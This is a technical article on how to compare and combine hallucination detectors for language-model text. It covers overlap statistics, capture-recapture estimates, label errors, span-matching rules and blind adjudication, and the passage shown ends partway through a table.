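Union recall is the share of hallucinations that at least one detector caught. Here it is 165 out of 200, or 82.5%, which is 7.5 percentage points higher than A's recall.

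A misses 25% of the spans and B misses 45%. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss 0.25 × 0.45 = 11.25% of the spans, and the union would catch the other 88.75%. In general, the expected union recall is *r*A + *r*B − *r*A*r*B, where *r*A and *r*B are the detectors' recalls. The actual union falls 6.25 points short, so the detectors share more misses than chance would produce. Song's unions also fell short of the recall expected from unrelated misses. A pair that falls short can still be worth running, since B here catches 15 spans that A misses.

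Each of the remaining measures summarises the whole table in one number. The last two columns below keep the same recalls but change how much the detectors' misses overlap. In the first of these columns, the misses are independent, and in the second, B catches nothing that A missed.

| Measure | How to compute it | Example | Independent misses | B adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's recall on A's misses | B only ÷ A's misses | 30% | 55% | 0% |
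| Union recall | caught by either ÷ all | 82.5% | 88.75% | 75% |
| Jaccard overlap of catches | both caught ÷ either caught | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Jaccard overlap of misses | both missed ÷ either missed | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Phi | (both × neither − A only × B only) ÷ √(A's catches × A's misses × B's catches × B's misses) | 0.29 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Yule's Q | (both × neither − A only × B only) ÷ (both × neither + A only × B only) | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
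| Double fault | both missed ÷ all | 0.175 | 0.1125 | 0.25 |

Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no variables. Yule's Q has the same sign as phi and is at least as far from zero. Q is easy to compute, but it reaches 1 whenever B has no unique catches, even if A has many. Phi can reach 1 only when the two detectors have the same recall, and with these recalls it can't exceed 0.64. Gorbett and colleagues therefore divide phi by its highest possible value. The result here is 0.45, so the excess overlap is 45% of the most it could be.

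They also split double fault into two parts. If *m*A and *m*B are the two miss rates, then

double fault = *m*A*m*B + phi × √(*m*A(1 − *m*A) × *m*B(1 − *m*B)).

In the example, the probability that both detectors miss an error is 0.1125 + 0.0625 = 0.175. Of the 35 spans that both missed, about 22 would be expected if their misses were independent, and the correlation adds about 13. Halving the correlation would reduce the 35 to about 29. Raising B's recall from 55% to 70%, with phi unchanged, would reduce it to about 27. So a more accurate second detector can be a better choice than one whose misses are less correlated with the first's.

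### How accuracy and thresholds change the measures

Several of these measures change with recall even when the relationship between the detectors doesn't. Suppose two detectors miss errors independently and each has a recall of 50%. The Jaccard overlap of their catches is 0.33, and so is the overlap of their misses. If both improve to 90%, the overlap of catches rises to 0.82, which makes the detectors look redundant, but the overlap of misses falls to 0.05, which makes them look complementary. Phi and Q are zero at both recall levels. Song warns that a lower Jaccard overlap between two models may come from different detection rates.

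Phi and Q still depend on how much a detector flags. Suppose B also flags, at random, 40% of everything it previously passed. It would catch 14 of the 35 spans that both detectors missed, raising its recall on A's misses from 30% to 58%. Phi would fall from 0.29 to 0.20, and Q from 0.60 to 0.44. By these measures B would be a better partner for A, even though it would recognise hallucinations no better than before and would flag at least 40% of the sound text.

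A low double fault can also mislead, because two detectors will rarely be wrong together if one misses few hallucinations and the other wrongly flags few sound responses. Liu and colleagues found that Decider and Sol were both wrong on only 4% of the RAGTruth items, which looked like a reason to use them together. But Sol missed about 56 of the 943 hallucinated responses, and Decider wrongly flagged about 55 of the 1,732 sound ones. They could therefore have been wrong together on at most about 111 of the 2,675 items, or 4.1%.

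The observed overlap is therefore close to the maximum, at least five-sixths of it allowing for rounding. Decider must also have missed most of the few hallucinations that Sol missed, so adding Decider's flags to Sol's would catch very few more. The two judges' errors look different mainly because Sol flags far more responses.

### What McNemar's test can't show

Researchers often compare two models on the same items with McNemar's test, which asks whether one model is right more often than the other. It uses only the items on which exactly one of them is right. If *b* is the number that only A gets right and *c* is the number that only B gets right, a common version of the statistic, given in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), is

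χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*).

With 55 unique catches for A and 15 for B, the statistic is about 21.7, and a difference this large would be very unlikely if the detectors had equal recall. So A has higher recall than B, but the statistic doesn't show that B complements A. If A had 40 unique catches and B had none, the statistic would be higher, at 38, and B would be useless as a second detector.

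If each detector instead caught 55 errors that the other missed, McNemar's statistic would be almost zero, even though together they would catch 55 more errors than either could alone. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar case. On Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, a Mistral model and Llama-3-8B differed on 241 questions. One model was right on 121 of them and the other on 120, so McNemar's test can't separate the two, although they got many different questions wrong.

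The test also leaves out the 35 spans that both detectors missed. That count doesn't affect which detector has higher recall, but it strongly affects how much their misses overlap. The misses are clearly related here, but they would be almost exactly independent if that count were 9 and the other three cells stayed the same.

### Controls for a fair comparison

Running detector A a second time may produce new catches without any second model, because a prompted language model can give different verdicts on the same text. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a retest of this kind. Anthropic's Opus 5 judged 18 flawed items and rejected 9 of them on the first run and 8 on the second. McNemar's test found no difference between the runs, but their verdicts matched on only 11 items. These counts imply that the second run caught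 3 of the 9 flaws the first had missed. Neither run rejected any of the 18 valid counterparts, so the extra catches brought no false alarms.

That is a third of the first run's misses, slightly more than B's 30% in our example. Phi between the two runs was only about 0.22, so a low correlation doesn't require a different model. These numbers are rough with only 18 items, but someone could easily credit a second model with catches that a repeat run would have made.

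The fairest test compares running A and B once each with running A twice, so that both options use the same number of calls. Suppose a second run of A catches 20 spans that the first missed, while B catches 15. A user limited to two calls should then run A twice, unless B's extra catches come with many fewer false alarms. Song's main comparison likewise compares one review from each of two models with two reviews by the same model.

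One repeat may not be enough. In three runs of the same reviewer, Song's matching program counted 56, 37 and 29 of the 150 planted errors as caught. A lucky or unlucky run could change which pair looks best, so averaging over several runs is safer. A fine-tuned tagger with fixed settings usually gives the same output every time, so changing its threshold is more useful than rerunning it.

**Matched false-alarm rates.** A more lenient detector will usually have more unique catches, as the random flags showed. So we should compare the union of A and B with A alone, after lowering A's threshold until it raises as many false alarms as the union. Suppose A raises 40 false alarms and B raises 30, with 10 in common, so the union raises 60. If A alone matches the union's 165 real spans at 60 false alarms, B adds nothing that a lower threshold couldn't. If A finds only 157, B's net contribution is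 8 spans rather than 15.

Gorbett and colleagues use a related control when comparing models' written answers with classifiers that read the models' hidden states. They adjust the thresholds so that both methods accept the same share of claims. They do this because many of the models they tested tended to answer yes when asked whether a claim was true, and two models that accept most claims will accept many of the same false ones. For example, if each misses 60% of the false claims, their misses must overlap on at least 20% of those claims.

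This is harder with a prompted detector that gives only a yes or no. Users can ask it for a confidence score, or run it several times and count the flags. If neither is possible, the random-flag calculation from the previous section gives a minimum that B should beat.

To be compared fairly, two detectors need the same items, the same prompt and the same rule for what counts as catching a span. If B sees the source document and A doesn't, B's extra catches may come from the document. In some of Song's conditions, the second model saw the original request and the first didn't, so the main comparison uses only reviews with the same prompt. Song's matching program compared keywords in the reviews with reference notes in Korean. In one run, 20 of the first model's 30 reviews were in English, so the program may have undercounted that model's catches and made the other model's catches look more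 unusual than they were.

We can measure B's recall on A's misses using only 50 of the test set's 200 spans. B caught 15 of those 50, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 19% to 44%. To narrow that to roughly 5 points either way, we would need about 320 of A's misses. That would take about 1,300 labelled hallucinations at A's current recall, and more if A's recall improves.

Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats every span as independent evidence. If 10 of B's 15 unique catches came from one long answer on a subject B happens to know, the result might not hold for other answers. The usual remedy is to resample whole documents. If the spans came from 80 documents, we would draw 80 documents at random, allowing repeats, and recompute the measure from all their spans. We would repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.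 Song resampled the 30 reviewed items in this way, rather than the 150 errors within them.

### Estimating how many errors both detectors missed

In practice, we may not know how many hallucinations the text contains. People can check every flag to separate real errors from false alarms, but they won't find the 35 spans that both detectors missed. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, can estimate the total.

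Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) explain capture-recapture in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*. Biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. If half of the second group have marks, the first catch probably included about half of the population. In software inspection, each inspector corresponds to a day's trapping, and a defect that two inspectors find counts as recaptured.

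For two detectors, the estimated total is the number of hallucinations A caught times the number B caught, divided by the number both caught. In the example, that is 150 × 110 ÷ 95, or about 174 hallucinations, when the true number is 200. The method therefore estimates that both detectors missed about 9 hallucinations when they really missed 35, and that the pair found 95% of the hallucinations when it really found 82.5%.

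A confidence interval accounts for chance, but not for the mistaken assumption that the detectors' catches are independent. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) gives Chapman's estimator, which is the usual correction for small samples, and a formula for its variance. In our example, these produce an interval from about 166 to 181, which excludes the true number.

The estimate is too low because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose 100 of the 200 spans are easy and 100 are hard. A catches 95 of the easy ones and 55 of the hard ones, while B catches 86 and 24. Even if the detectors' catches are independent within each group, both will catch about 82 of the easy spans and 13 of the hard ones, which gives the 95 in our table. Nearly all of the 35 spans that both missed will be hard. Two detectors' results may therefore be correlated only because both tend to miss the hard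 errors, even if they work in different ways.

In this example, estimating the two groups separately would give the correct total. Briand and colleagues describe a simulation by Vander Wiel and Votta in which grouping defects this way improved the estimates. But with real text, we rarely know in advance which hallucinations are hard to detect.

Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on NASA staff's inspections of requirements documents with a known number of defects. The estimates were usually too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. They recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Two detectors are fewer than the four inspectors the method needed, and two language models may miss more of the same errors than two people do.

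The error can be large. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) recounts how Lawrence and Giles used the overlap between search engines to estimate the size of the web in 1998. They treated the result as a lower bound because the engines tended to find the same pages. A later analysis that allowed for some pages being easier to find put the figure about 2.5 times higher.

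Other mistakes push the estimate up. Ecologists who identify animals from genetic samples sometimes misread a sample and record an animal that doesn't exist. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that these "ghosts" add to the count but never reappear, so the population looks too large. Counting false alarms as real errors would have the same effect here, and so would matching spans poorly. If we failed to match 10 of the 95 shared catches, the estimate would rise from 174 to 194, which is closer to the truth only because two mistakes partly cancel out.

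An estimate from two detectors is best treated as a rough minimum, and only after someone has checked the flags. A third detector can help check whether the first two are independent, but it won't reveal errors that all three are very unlikely to catch. Results with language models have been modest so far. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) mentions an attempt to count labelling errors with several LLM judges, which gave valid intervals that were too wide to be much help.

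Gorbett and colleagues have a different way to find shared errors without labels. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models accept both, they share an error. In one illustration, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true claim. From those 6 pairs, we would know that the shared error rate was at least 6%. The method can't detect the other four errors, where both models accept only the false claim. It also needs claims with clear opposites, which makes it difficult to use on spans in ordinary prose.

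### Whether diversity predicts a better combination

In *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) studied ten measures of how much classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) differ, including phi, Yule's Q and double fault. They wanted to know whether more diverse teams of classifiers would make better decisions by majority vote.

In their first experiment, they simulated teams of three, five or nine classifiers with nearly equal accuracy, in which every pair was about equally related. Diversity predicted the benefit of voting, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.99. They then listed every possible pattern of results for three classifiers that were each right on 18 of 30 items. Some pairs within these teams could be much more alike than others, and the correlations fell to between 0.51 and 0.74.

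The results were worse with real data. Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 teams of three classifiers to tell benign from malignant breast tumours. No diversity measure had a correlation above 0.47 with the team's improvement over its best member, and for majority voting the highest was 0.38. In a fourth experiment, on two other datasets, the average correlations between diversity and team accuracy were between 0.08 and 0.30, although the double-fault measure reached 0.95 in one case. Kuncheva and Whitaker concluded that it was sensible to seek diverse classifiers, but that nobody yet knew how to measure diversity in a way that helped build better teams.

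*An analysis of diversity measures* (Tang, Suganthan and Yao, 2006) offers an explanation for why teams of classifiers with the same diversity score can differ in majority-vote accuracy. All six measures it analyses depend on the classifiers' average accuracy and on a total, calculated by counting how many classifiers got each item wrong, squaring each count and adding the squares. A majority vote fails only on items that most of the classifiers get wrong. Two teams can match on both average accuracy and this total but have their errors distributed differently across items, so one team's majority vote can fail more often.

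In one of Kuncheva and Whitaker's examples, three classifiers were each right on 18 of 30 items, and their errors were negatively correlated on average, which suggests high diversity. Yet a majority vote was right on only 17 items, fewer than any classifier alone. On the remaining 13, only one classifier was right, and the other two outvoted it.

If those 30 items were all hallucinations, the union rule would catch them all, because at least one classifier was right each time. So the disappointing results for majority voting don't directly apply to unions. For two detectors, union recall is exactly 1 minus double fault, as long as both are measured only on real hallucinations. But this double fault figure excludes false alarms, so it can't show whether the union would have a better F1.

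### Measures made for language models

A yes-or-no verdict can be wrong in only one way, but a multiple-choice question has several wrong answers a language model can choose. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. With four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The baseline for a question with *k* options is 1 ÷ (*k* − 1), averaged over the questions.

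This measure isn't useful for detectors that only flag or pass, because two detectors that miss the same hallucination always give the same wrong verdict. It becomes useful if the detectors also choose among several types of error or suggest a correction. For example, if two detectors each chose a wrong error type out of six, they would choose the same one by chance a fifth of the time. The measure also doesn't measure how often both detectors are wrong, so it should accompany double fault rather than replace it.

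For ratings on a scale, Kim and colleagues subtract a human rating from each model's rating and correlate the differences. We could do the same with detectors that give probabilities, by subtracting the share of annotators who marked each span. But mistakes in the human ratings affect both models' differences in the same way, which can make the models look more alike than they are.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an older measure called error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues used to compare image classifiers with people. It adjusts for the fact that two accurate models will agree often by chance:

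error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

In our example, A and B agree on the 95 spans that both caught and the 35 that both missed, so observed agreement is 130 out of 200, or 0.65. If their results were independent, expected agreement would be 0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.525. Error consistency is therefore (0.65 − 0.525) ÷ (1 − 0.525), or about 0.26. A value of 0 means the two agree as often as independent detectors with the same recall would, and a negative value means they agree less often.

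Goel and colleagues extend this into a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which uses the same formula but treats different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the models' confidence. Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all items. If A gives a 90% probability that a span is hallucinated and B gives 60%, their agreement on that span is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58.

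To calculate expected agreement, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer. CAPA assumes that independent models would spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong answers, so for questions with *k* options,

expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) ÷ (*k* − 1).

When the number of options varies, CAPA averages 1 ÷ (*k* − 1) over the questions. With two options and no probabilities, CAPA equals error consistency, so it would also be 0.26 for A and B.

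The probabilities matter most near the threshold. If one detector gives a span a 51% chance of being hallucinated and the other gives 49%, a 50% threshold produces opposite verdicts. CAPA's observed agreement for that span is about 0.50. If the detectors instead give 99% and 51%, both flag the span, but the observed agreement is nearly the same, at 0.51. CAPA is therefore better for studying how similar two models are, while someone deciding whether to run both should also compare their final verdicts, because those determine which hallucinations get caught.

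## Checking that an extra catch is a real error

The counts of misses and unique catches so far depend on the gold labels being right. If a label is wrong, a unique catch may be correct text that an annotator and one detector both marked by mistake, and a false alarm may be a real error that the annotators overlooked.

Even in a good test set, wrong labels gather where the detectors disagree with the annotators or with each other. In the earlier example, detector A caught 150 of 200 gold spans, B caught 110, and 15 of B's catches were unique. Suppose 20 of the 200 spans are really sound text. If A flags 10% of this mislabelled text, B flags 20%, and their flags are independent, the bad labels fall like this:

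| | Gold spans | Bad labels among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both caught | 95 | 0.4 | under 1% |
| Only A caught | 55 | 1.6 | 3% |
| Only B caught | 15 | 3.6 | 24% |
| Neither caught | 35 | 14.4 | 41% |

Only 10% of the labels are bad, but they make up about a quarter of B's unique catches. Removing them cuts those catches from 15 to about 11 but raises B's recall on A's misses from 30% to 36%, because most of the bad labels were on spans neither detector flagged. Bad labels can therefore make a second detector look better or worse than it is.

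### What a detector's misses turn out to be

Huang and Lane examined the gold spans that GPT-5-mini missed in SHAM-Bench. With reasoning turned on, the model's marks overlapped 7,542 of the 10,066 gold spans, or 75%. They then had GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, assign a cause to each of the 2,524 it missed.

GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of the missed spans, about 1,600, to labelling error. This category includes text that the source supports, fair paraphrases, duplicate spans and stray fragments. Most of the other misses were subtle. In 14% of the missed spans, the answer stretched a supported claim, and in 11% it added a detail, such as calling a restaurant casual when the record had no information about its atmosphere.

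If GPT-5.4 was right every time, GPT-5-mini's recall was about 89% rather than 75%, and a second detector would have only about 900 errors left to catch instead of 2,500. But no expert checked GPT-5.4's decisions. Two models from the same company may also miss the same errors, in which case GPT-5.4 would have classified some real errors as bad labels. And it reviewed only the misses, so any bad labels among the 7,542 overlapped spans still count as successes.

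### What people decide when they review disputes

Adjudication, a further check that settles a disputed verdict, gives better evidence when people do it. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) used two sets of news summaries with existing human labels, QAGS-C and SummEval. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each summary, explained their verdict and quoted the first unsupported phrase they found. Two of the researchers then reviewed disagreements among the two models and the original label, covering all 41 in QAGS-C and the first 100 in SummEval.

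When GPT disagreed with both Gemini and the original label, the reviewers sided with GPT 8% of the time on QAGS-C and 30% on SummEval. When Gemini disagreed with both GPT and the original label, they sided with Gemini 75% and 74% of the time. These figures may not be enough to conclude that a lone flag from Gemini deserves trust and one from GPT doesn't.

However, these rates also include cases where a model was alone in calling a summary sound. GPT did this in 19 of its 22 lone verdicts, while 31 of Gemini's 35 were flags. The reviewers upheld all three of GPT's lone flags and 26 of Gemini's 31, but only one of the 23 lone verdicts that a summary was sound. The gap between the models' rates therefore comes mostly from the kind of verdict each tended to give alone. Three flags are too few to tell whether GPT's lone flags are reliable.

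Regrouping the same cases by their original label shows how each kind of dispute turned out:

| Original label | Models' verdicts | Usual scoring | Reviewers found a hallucination, QAGS-C | Reviewers found a hallucination, SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | One flags, one passes | Unique catch | 13 of 13 | 9 of 10 |
| Hallucinated | Both pass | Shared miss | 5 of 11 | 8 of 29 |
| Sound | One flags, one passes | False alarm | 7 of 7 | 22 of 27 |
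| Sound | Both flag | Two false alarms | 9 of 10 | 34 of 34 |

The reviewers confirmed almost all of the unique catches, perhaps because the original annotators and one model had both flagged the same summary. But they also decided that 72 of the 78 supposed false alarms were real errors, and they rejected most of the hallucination labels that neither model supported. SummEval's labelling rule may explain some of these rejected labels, because it counted a summary as hallucinated if any one of three experts gave it less than full marks for consistency.

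Rescoring also increased Gemini's accuracy lead on QAGS-C from less than 2 points to 6, and reduced GPT's lead on SummEval from 1.8 points to an estimated 0.3.

The review wasn't blind, though. The reviewers saw the original label and both models' explanations, and only the explanation for a flag could cite a specific phrase as evidence. They decided that the summary was hallucinated in 83% of the QAGS-C disputes and 73% of the SummEval ones, so they may have found flags easier to accept than to refute. If the reviewers still disagreed after discussion, the models' verdicts counted as two of the five deciding votes. The labels also apply to whole summaries, so a model could get credit for a catch even if it pointed to the wrong phrase.

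### Errors that annotators and a model each missed

In long medical answers, people overlook many more errors. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, and split them into sections at the line breaks. Medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers did a first pass of annotation, and GPT-5 checked the same sections. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers then separately reviewed 834 sections, nearly all because the annotators had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5.

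GPT-5 alone had flagged 389 of those sections. Its recall against the medical experts' decisions was 71%, compared with 21% for an individual first-pass annotator. But GPT-5 also missed 173 sections in which the experts found an error, and the annotators had flagged at least 138 of these. Dropping the annotators would have lost those errors, though many fewer than dropping GPT-5 would have lost.

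Without the review, nearly all of GPT-5's flags would have looked like false alarms. Among the sections where all the first-pass annotators agreed, they had marked only six as wrong. GPT-5 flagged five of those six, but it also flagged hundreds that the annotators had passed, so its precision was 2%. After the review, its precision was 90%.

That 90% probably overstates GPT-5's performance, because its own flags determined many of the sections the reviewers saw. When Cecil and Freedman scored new runs of GPT-5 and runs of Gemini, precision and recall both fell. These runs could flag sections nobody had reviewed, and those flags counted as false alarms even if they were right. Recall was still far above that of an individual annotator.

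The reviewers' decisions aren't a perfect standard either. Two medical experts who saw the same section agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. Much of this agreement could be chance, since both groups judged most sections to be wrong. Reviewers also read comments from the annotators and GPT-5, and some experts changed their verdict to "error" only after reading them. A convincing but mistaken comment could have the same effect.

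Cecil and Freedman repeated the check on MedExpert, an existing set of medical answers that experts had labelled. They sent new medical experts sections that only GPT-5 had flagged, and the experts confirmed errors in 78% of them. Some of these errors were outside the scope of MedExpert's labelling, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis. Others could have harmed a patient, including a claim about how much bleeding is normal after the procedure.

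### Labels that answer a different question

An annotator and a detector can both follow their instructions and still disagree, because a statement can be true but unsupported. In question-answering tests, the only source is often a short reference answer, so a detector told to flag anything the reference doesn't support will also flag correct extra detail.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. One person labelled 900 short answers for factual correctness, and a second labelled 300 of them. They agreed strongly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Seven language models then labelled the answers using differently worded prompts.

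When prompted to check whether the reference supported the answer, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 381 of the 499 correct answers and missed 4 of the 401 incorrect ones. When prompted to look for contradictions and false specific claims instead, it wrongly flagged 76 and missed 47. Claude Opus 4.7 applied the first prompt less strictly and wrongly flagged only 84 correct answers. Even with a more capable model, the prompt still needs to define exactly what counts as an error.

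Unsuitable gold labels can make false alarms look like unique catches. Valjakka and colleagues also tested an entailment model, which checks whether one text follows from another. It labelled 468 of the 499 correct answers as hallucinated because they included details missing from the short references. With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged at least 297 correct answers that Opus passed. If the entailment model had supplied the gold labels, at least 266 of those would have counted as GPT-5.4's unique catches, even though the human annotator found nothing wrong with them.

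### Where an error begins and ends

Evaluating spans also requires a rule for when a detector's span matches a gold span. Belikova and Rykov compare several. Exact matching requires the two spans to start and end at the same character. Overlap matching requires some shared text, as little as one character in its loosest form. Containment requires the detector's span to lie entirely inside the gold one.

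In the Japan Airlines answer, the stronger detector missed the false date, which the annotator marked as "1989". Suppose the weaker detector marks "in 1989". Overlap matching counts this as a unique catch, but the exact and containment rules count it as a miss plus a false alarm because of the extra word "in". If the annotator had marked "in 1989" and the detector only "1989", containment would count the catch but exact matching still wouldn't.

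Belikova and Rykov turn containment into a score called Span Coverage F1:

- prediction coverage = detector's spans that lie inside a gold span ÷ all the detector's spans
- gold coverage = gold spans that contain at least one of the detector's spans ÷ all gold spans
- Span Coverage F1 = harmonic mean of the two

Suppose a detector marks "public vote" and "in 1989". The first lies inside the gold span "After a public vote", and the second extends one word beyond its gold span. Both coverages are one half, so the score is 0.5. Exact matching would give an F1 of 0, and the loosest overlap rule would give 1.

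A narrower mark is accepted because people often differ in this way. When two annotators of the English Mu-SHROOM answers marked different text, one person's spans lay inside the other's in 22% of cases. Belikova and Rykov took examples in which one annotator's marks fell within the combined marks of the others. These examples scored 1.00 on Span Coverage F1 but 0.03 on exact matching.

The new score does not measure how much of each error a detector marks. Marking one character in every gold span also earns 1.00, although it covers about 3% of the hallucinated text. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting the score alongside a measure of overlap.

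Counting any overlap as a catch has the opposite weakness, because a detector that marks whole sentences will overlap with most of the errors in them. Huang and Lane's count of 7,542 spans used overlap of any length, and where GPT-5-mini marked more than the annotator had, it marked an average of 23 extra words. A compromise is to require a minimum overlap. Belikova and Rykov adapt one such rule from software for locating text in images. The mark must cover at least 80% of the gold span, and at least 40% of the mark must lie inside that span. By that rule, "in 1989" counts as a catch.

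The safest way to compare detectors is to count unique catches under both a strict and a loose rule. If detector B has 15 unique catches under loose overlap and 4 under exact matching, someone should read the other 11 before deciding that B found anything new.

### How well people agree on spans

People often disagree when they mark errors in the same text. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), seven of the researchers marked errors in the same 12 short texts, such as weather forecasts written from data. The average F1 between pairs of annotators was 0.44, even with partial credit for overlapping spans of the same error type.

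The researchers also hired crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test, and later checked 108 of the crowdworkers' marks. They judged 49 fully correct and 31 wrong, and another 17 had the wrong error type. They also checked language models' marks without knowing which model had made them, and judged about half correct. Those correct marks had only 24% character overlap with the human ones, or 51% if the error type didn't have to match. A test that used the crowdworkers' marks as gold labels would have counted many of the models' correct marks as false alarms.

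Professional annotators do little better on translations. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared the errors people marked in data from two annual translation competitions. Even when two marks needed to share only one character to match, the F1 between annotators was 0.51 on the 2023 data and 0.45 on the 2025 data. Many translation errors are matters of grammar or style, so agreement on factual errors may be higher. On the 2023 data, agreement was higher for major errors (0.45) than for minor ones (0.33).

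A detector that scores 0.5 against one person's spans may therefore agree with that person about as well as another annotator would. One person's labels can still be used to rank detectors whose scores are far apart, but a handful of catches unique to one detector could easily come from the annotator's habits.

### Test sets built from disagreements

Some test sets contain mostly disputed cases by design. To build *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran five detectors on summaries by ten language models. They kept source passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries, then had people label those summaries. This saved the annotators from spending time on obvious errors.

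The best detector tested in FaithBench had a balanced accuracy of only 62%, and many were close to 50%. These scores understate accuracy on ordinary summaries because FaithBench favors summaries on which detectors disagreed. When two detectors give opposite verdicts, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy on a set made only of their disagreements must be 50%, even if both are right 95% of the time elsewhere. FaithBench used five detectors and includes some summaries on which they agreed, so the average isn't fixed at 50%, but the selection still lowers scores. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings may not hold on all samples.

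The same selection makes detectors look more complementary than they are. It leaves out most errors that all the detectors caught or all missed, and keeps those on which they differ. The share of A's misses that B catches would probably be higher in such a set than in ordinary text.

The labels are also harder to get right. In FaithBench's first round, annotators worked independently, and their agreement on some batches was no better than chance. It rose considerably after they discussed their differences. FaithBench also uses a "benign" label for additions that the source doesn't support but that are true or reasonable, and a "questionable" label for cases where people may reasonably disagree.

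### A procedure for blind adjudication

The studies above suggest a way to check a second detector before paying for it:

1. **Fix the rules.** Decide whether an error means text that the source doesn't support or text that is false, and choose how spans will match. Give reviewers and prompted detectors the same definition.

2. **Pool all the flags.** Combine the marks from both detectors with the gold spans, and show overlapping marks as one passage. Organisers of search-engine competitions use a similar method, in which people judge only the documents that at least one system returned. If someone adds a third detector later, its new flags need review too, or they will count as false alarms by default.

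3. **Hide where each flag came from.** Reviewers should see the answer and the evidence, but not the gold label, the detector's name or its explanation. Mixing in passages that nobody flagged keeps them from assuming that every passage contains an error. If they need an explanation to understand a technical claim, they can give a first verdict, read it and then give a second. Recording both verdicts shows how often the explanation changed their minds.

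4. **Review the disputed cases and a sample of the agreed ones.** Two people should independently judge every passage on which the detectors and the gold label don't all agree. They should also judge a random sample of the passages that all three marked and of the text that none of them did. Atasoy and colleagues simply assumed that the unanimous cases were right. Suppose reviewers check 200 of 2,000 unflagged sentences and find 3 errors. That suggests about 30 errors that everyone missed, though with so few found the true number could be anywhere from about 6 to 86.

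5. **Rescore both detectors.** Suppose B had 15 unique catches and 20 false alarms that A did not raise. If reviewers reject 3 of the catches but decide that 6 of the false alarms are real errors, B has 18 real unique catches and 17 extra false alarms. Where the reviewers can't agree, the case should stay marked as unresolved. Counting all the unresolved cases first for B and then against it gives a range for what B adds.

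## Detecting errors in text another model wrote

Blind review can show that a second detector's extra catches are real errors, but not why the first detector missed them. The first detector may have missed them because it also wrote the text. A model that has learned a wrong date may write it in an answer and then fail to flag it when checking. A different model may have learned the right date, even if it has learned fewer facts overall.

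An outside model may also catch more errors because it is better at checking. Most experiments change both who wrote the text and how good the checker is, so they can't fully separate these explanations.

### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model gives every time. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's most likely answer to a question was wrong and 15 more answers, sampled with moderate randomness, all meant the same thing as the first. The label is approximate, because a wrong answer that the model gives 95% of the time still has a 46% chance of appearing in all 15 extra samples.

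A common way to detect a model's errors is to sample it again. For example, semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they vary, because a model's answers tend to vary more when it is guessing. But this doesn't work well for self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer. On science questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones, slightly worse than chance.

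Other methods that use only the model that wrote the text also did worse on self-consistent errors. When Tan and colleagues asked Llama whether its own answer was true, the AUROC was 0.76 for inconsistent errors and 0.63 for self-consistent ones. For a classifier trained on Llama's hidden states, it was 0.92 and 0.79. Larger models don't seem to solve the problem either. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

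Different models often have different self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. Llama would not necessarily catch the other 90%, because it might give a different wrong answer or vary between several.

To test detection directly, Tan and colleagues had an outside model read each question and answer, and trained a second classifier on its hidden states. They took a weighted average of the two classifiers' scores. On Llama-3.1-8B's science answers, this raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. In that test, the outside model was Qwen2.5-14B, a different and larger model.

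They also tried four outside models on science answers from Qwen2.5-7B, whose own hidden states gave an AUROC of 0.825:

| Outside model | Same family as the author? | Outside model alone | Combined with the author |
|---|---|---|---|
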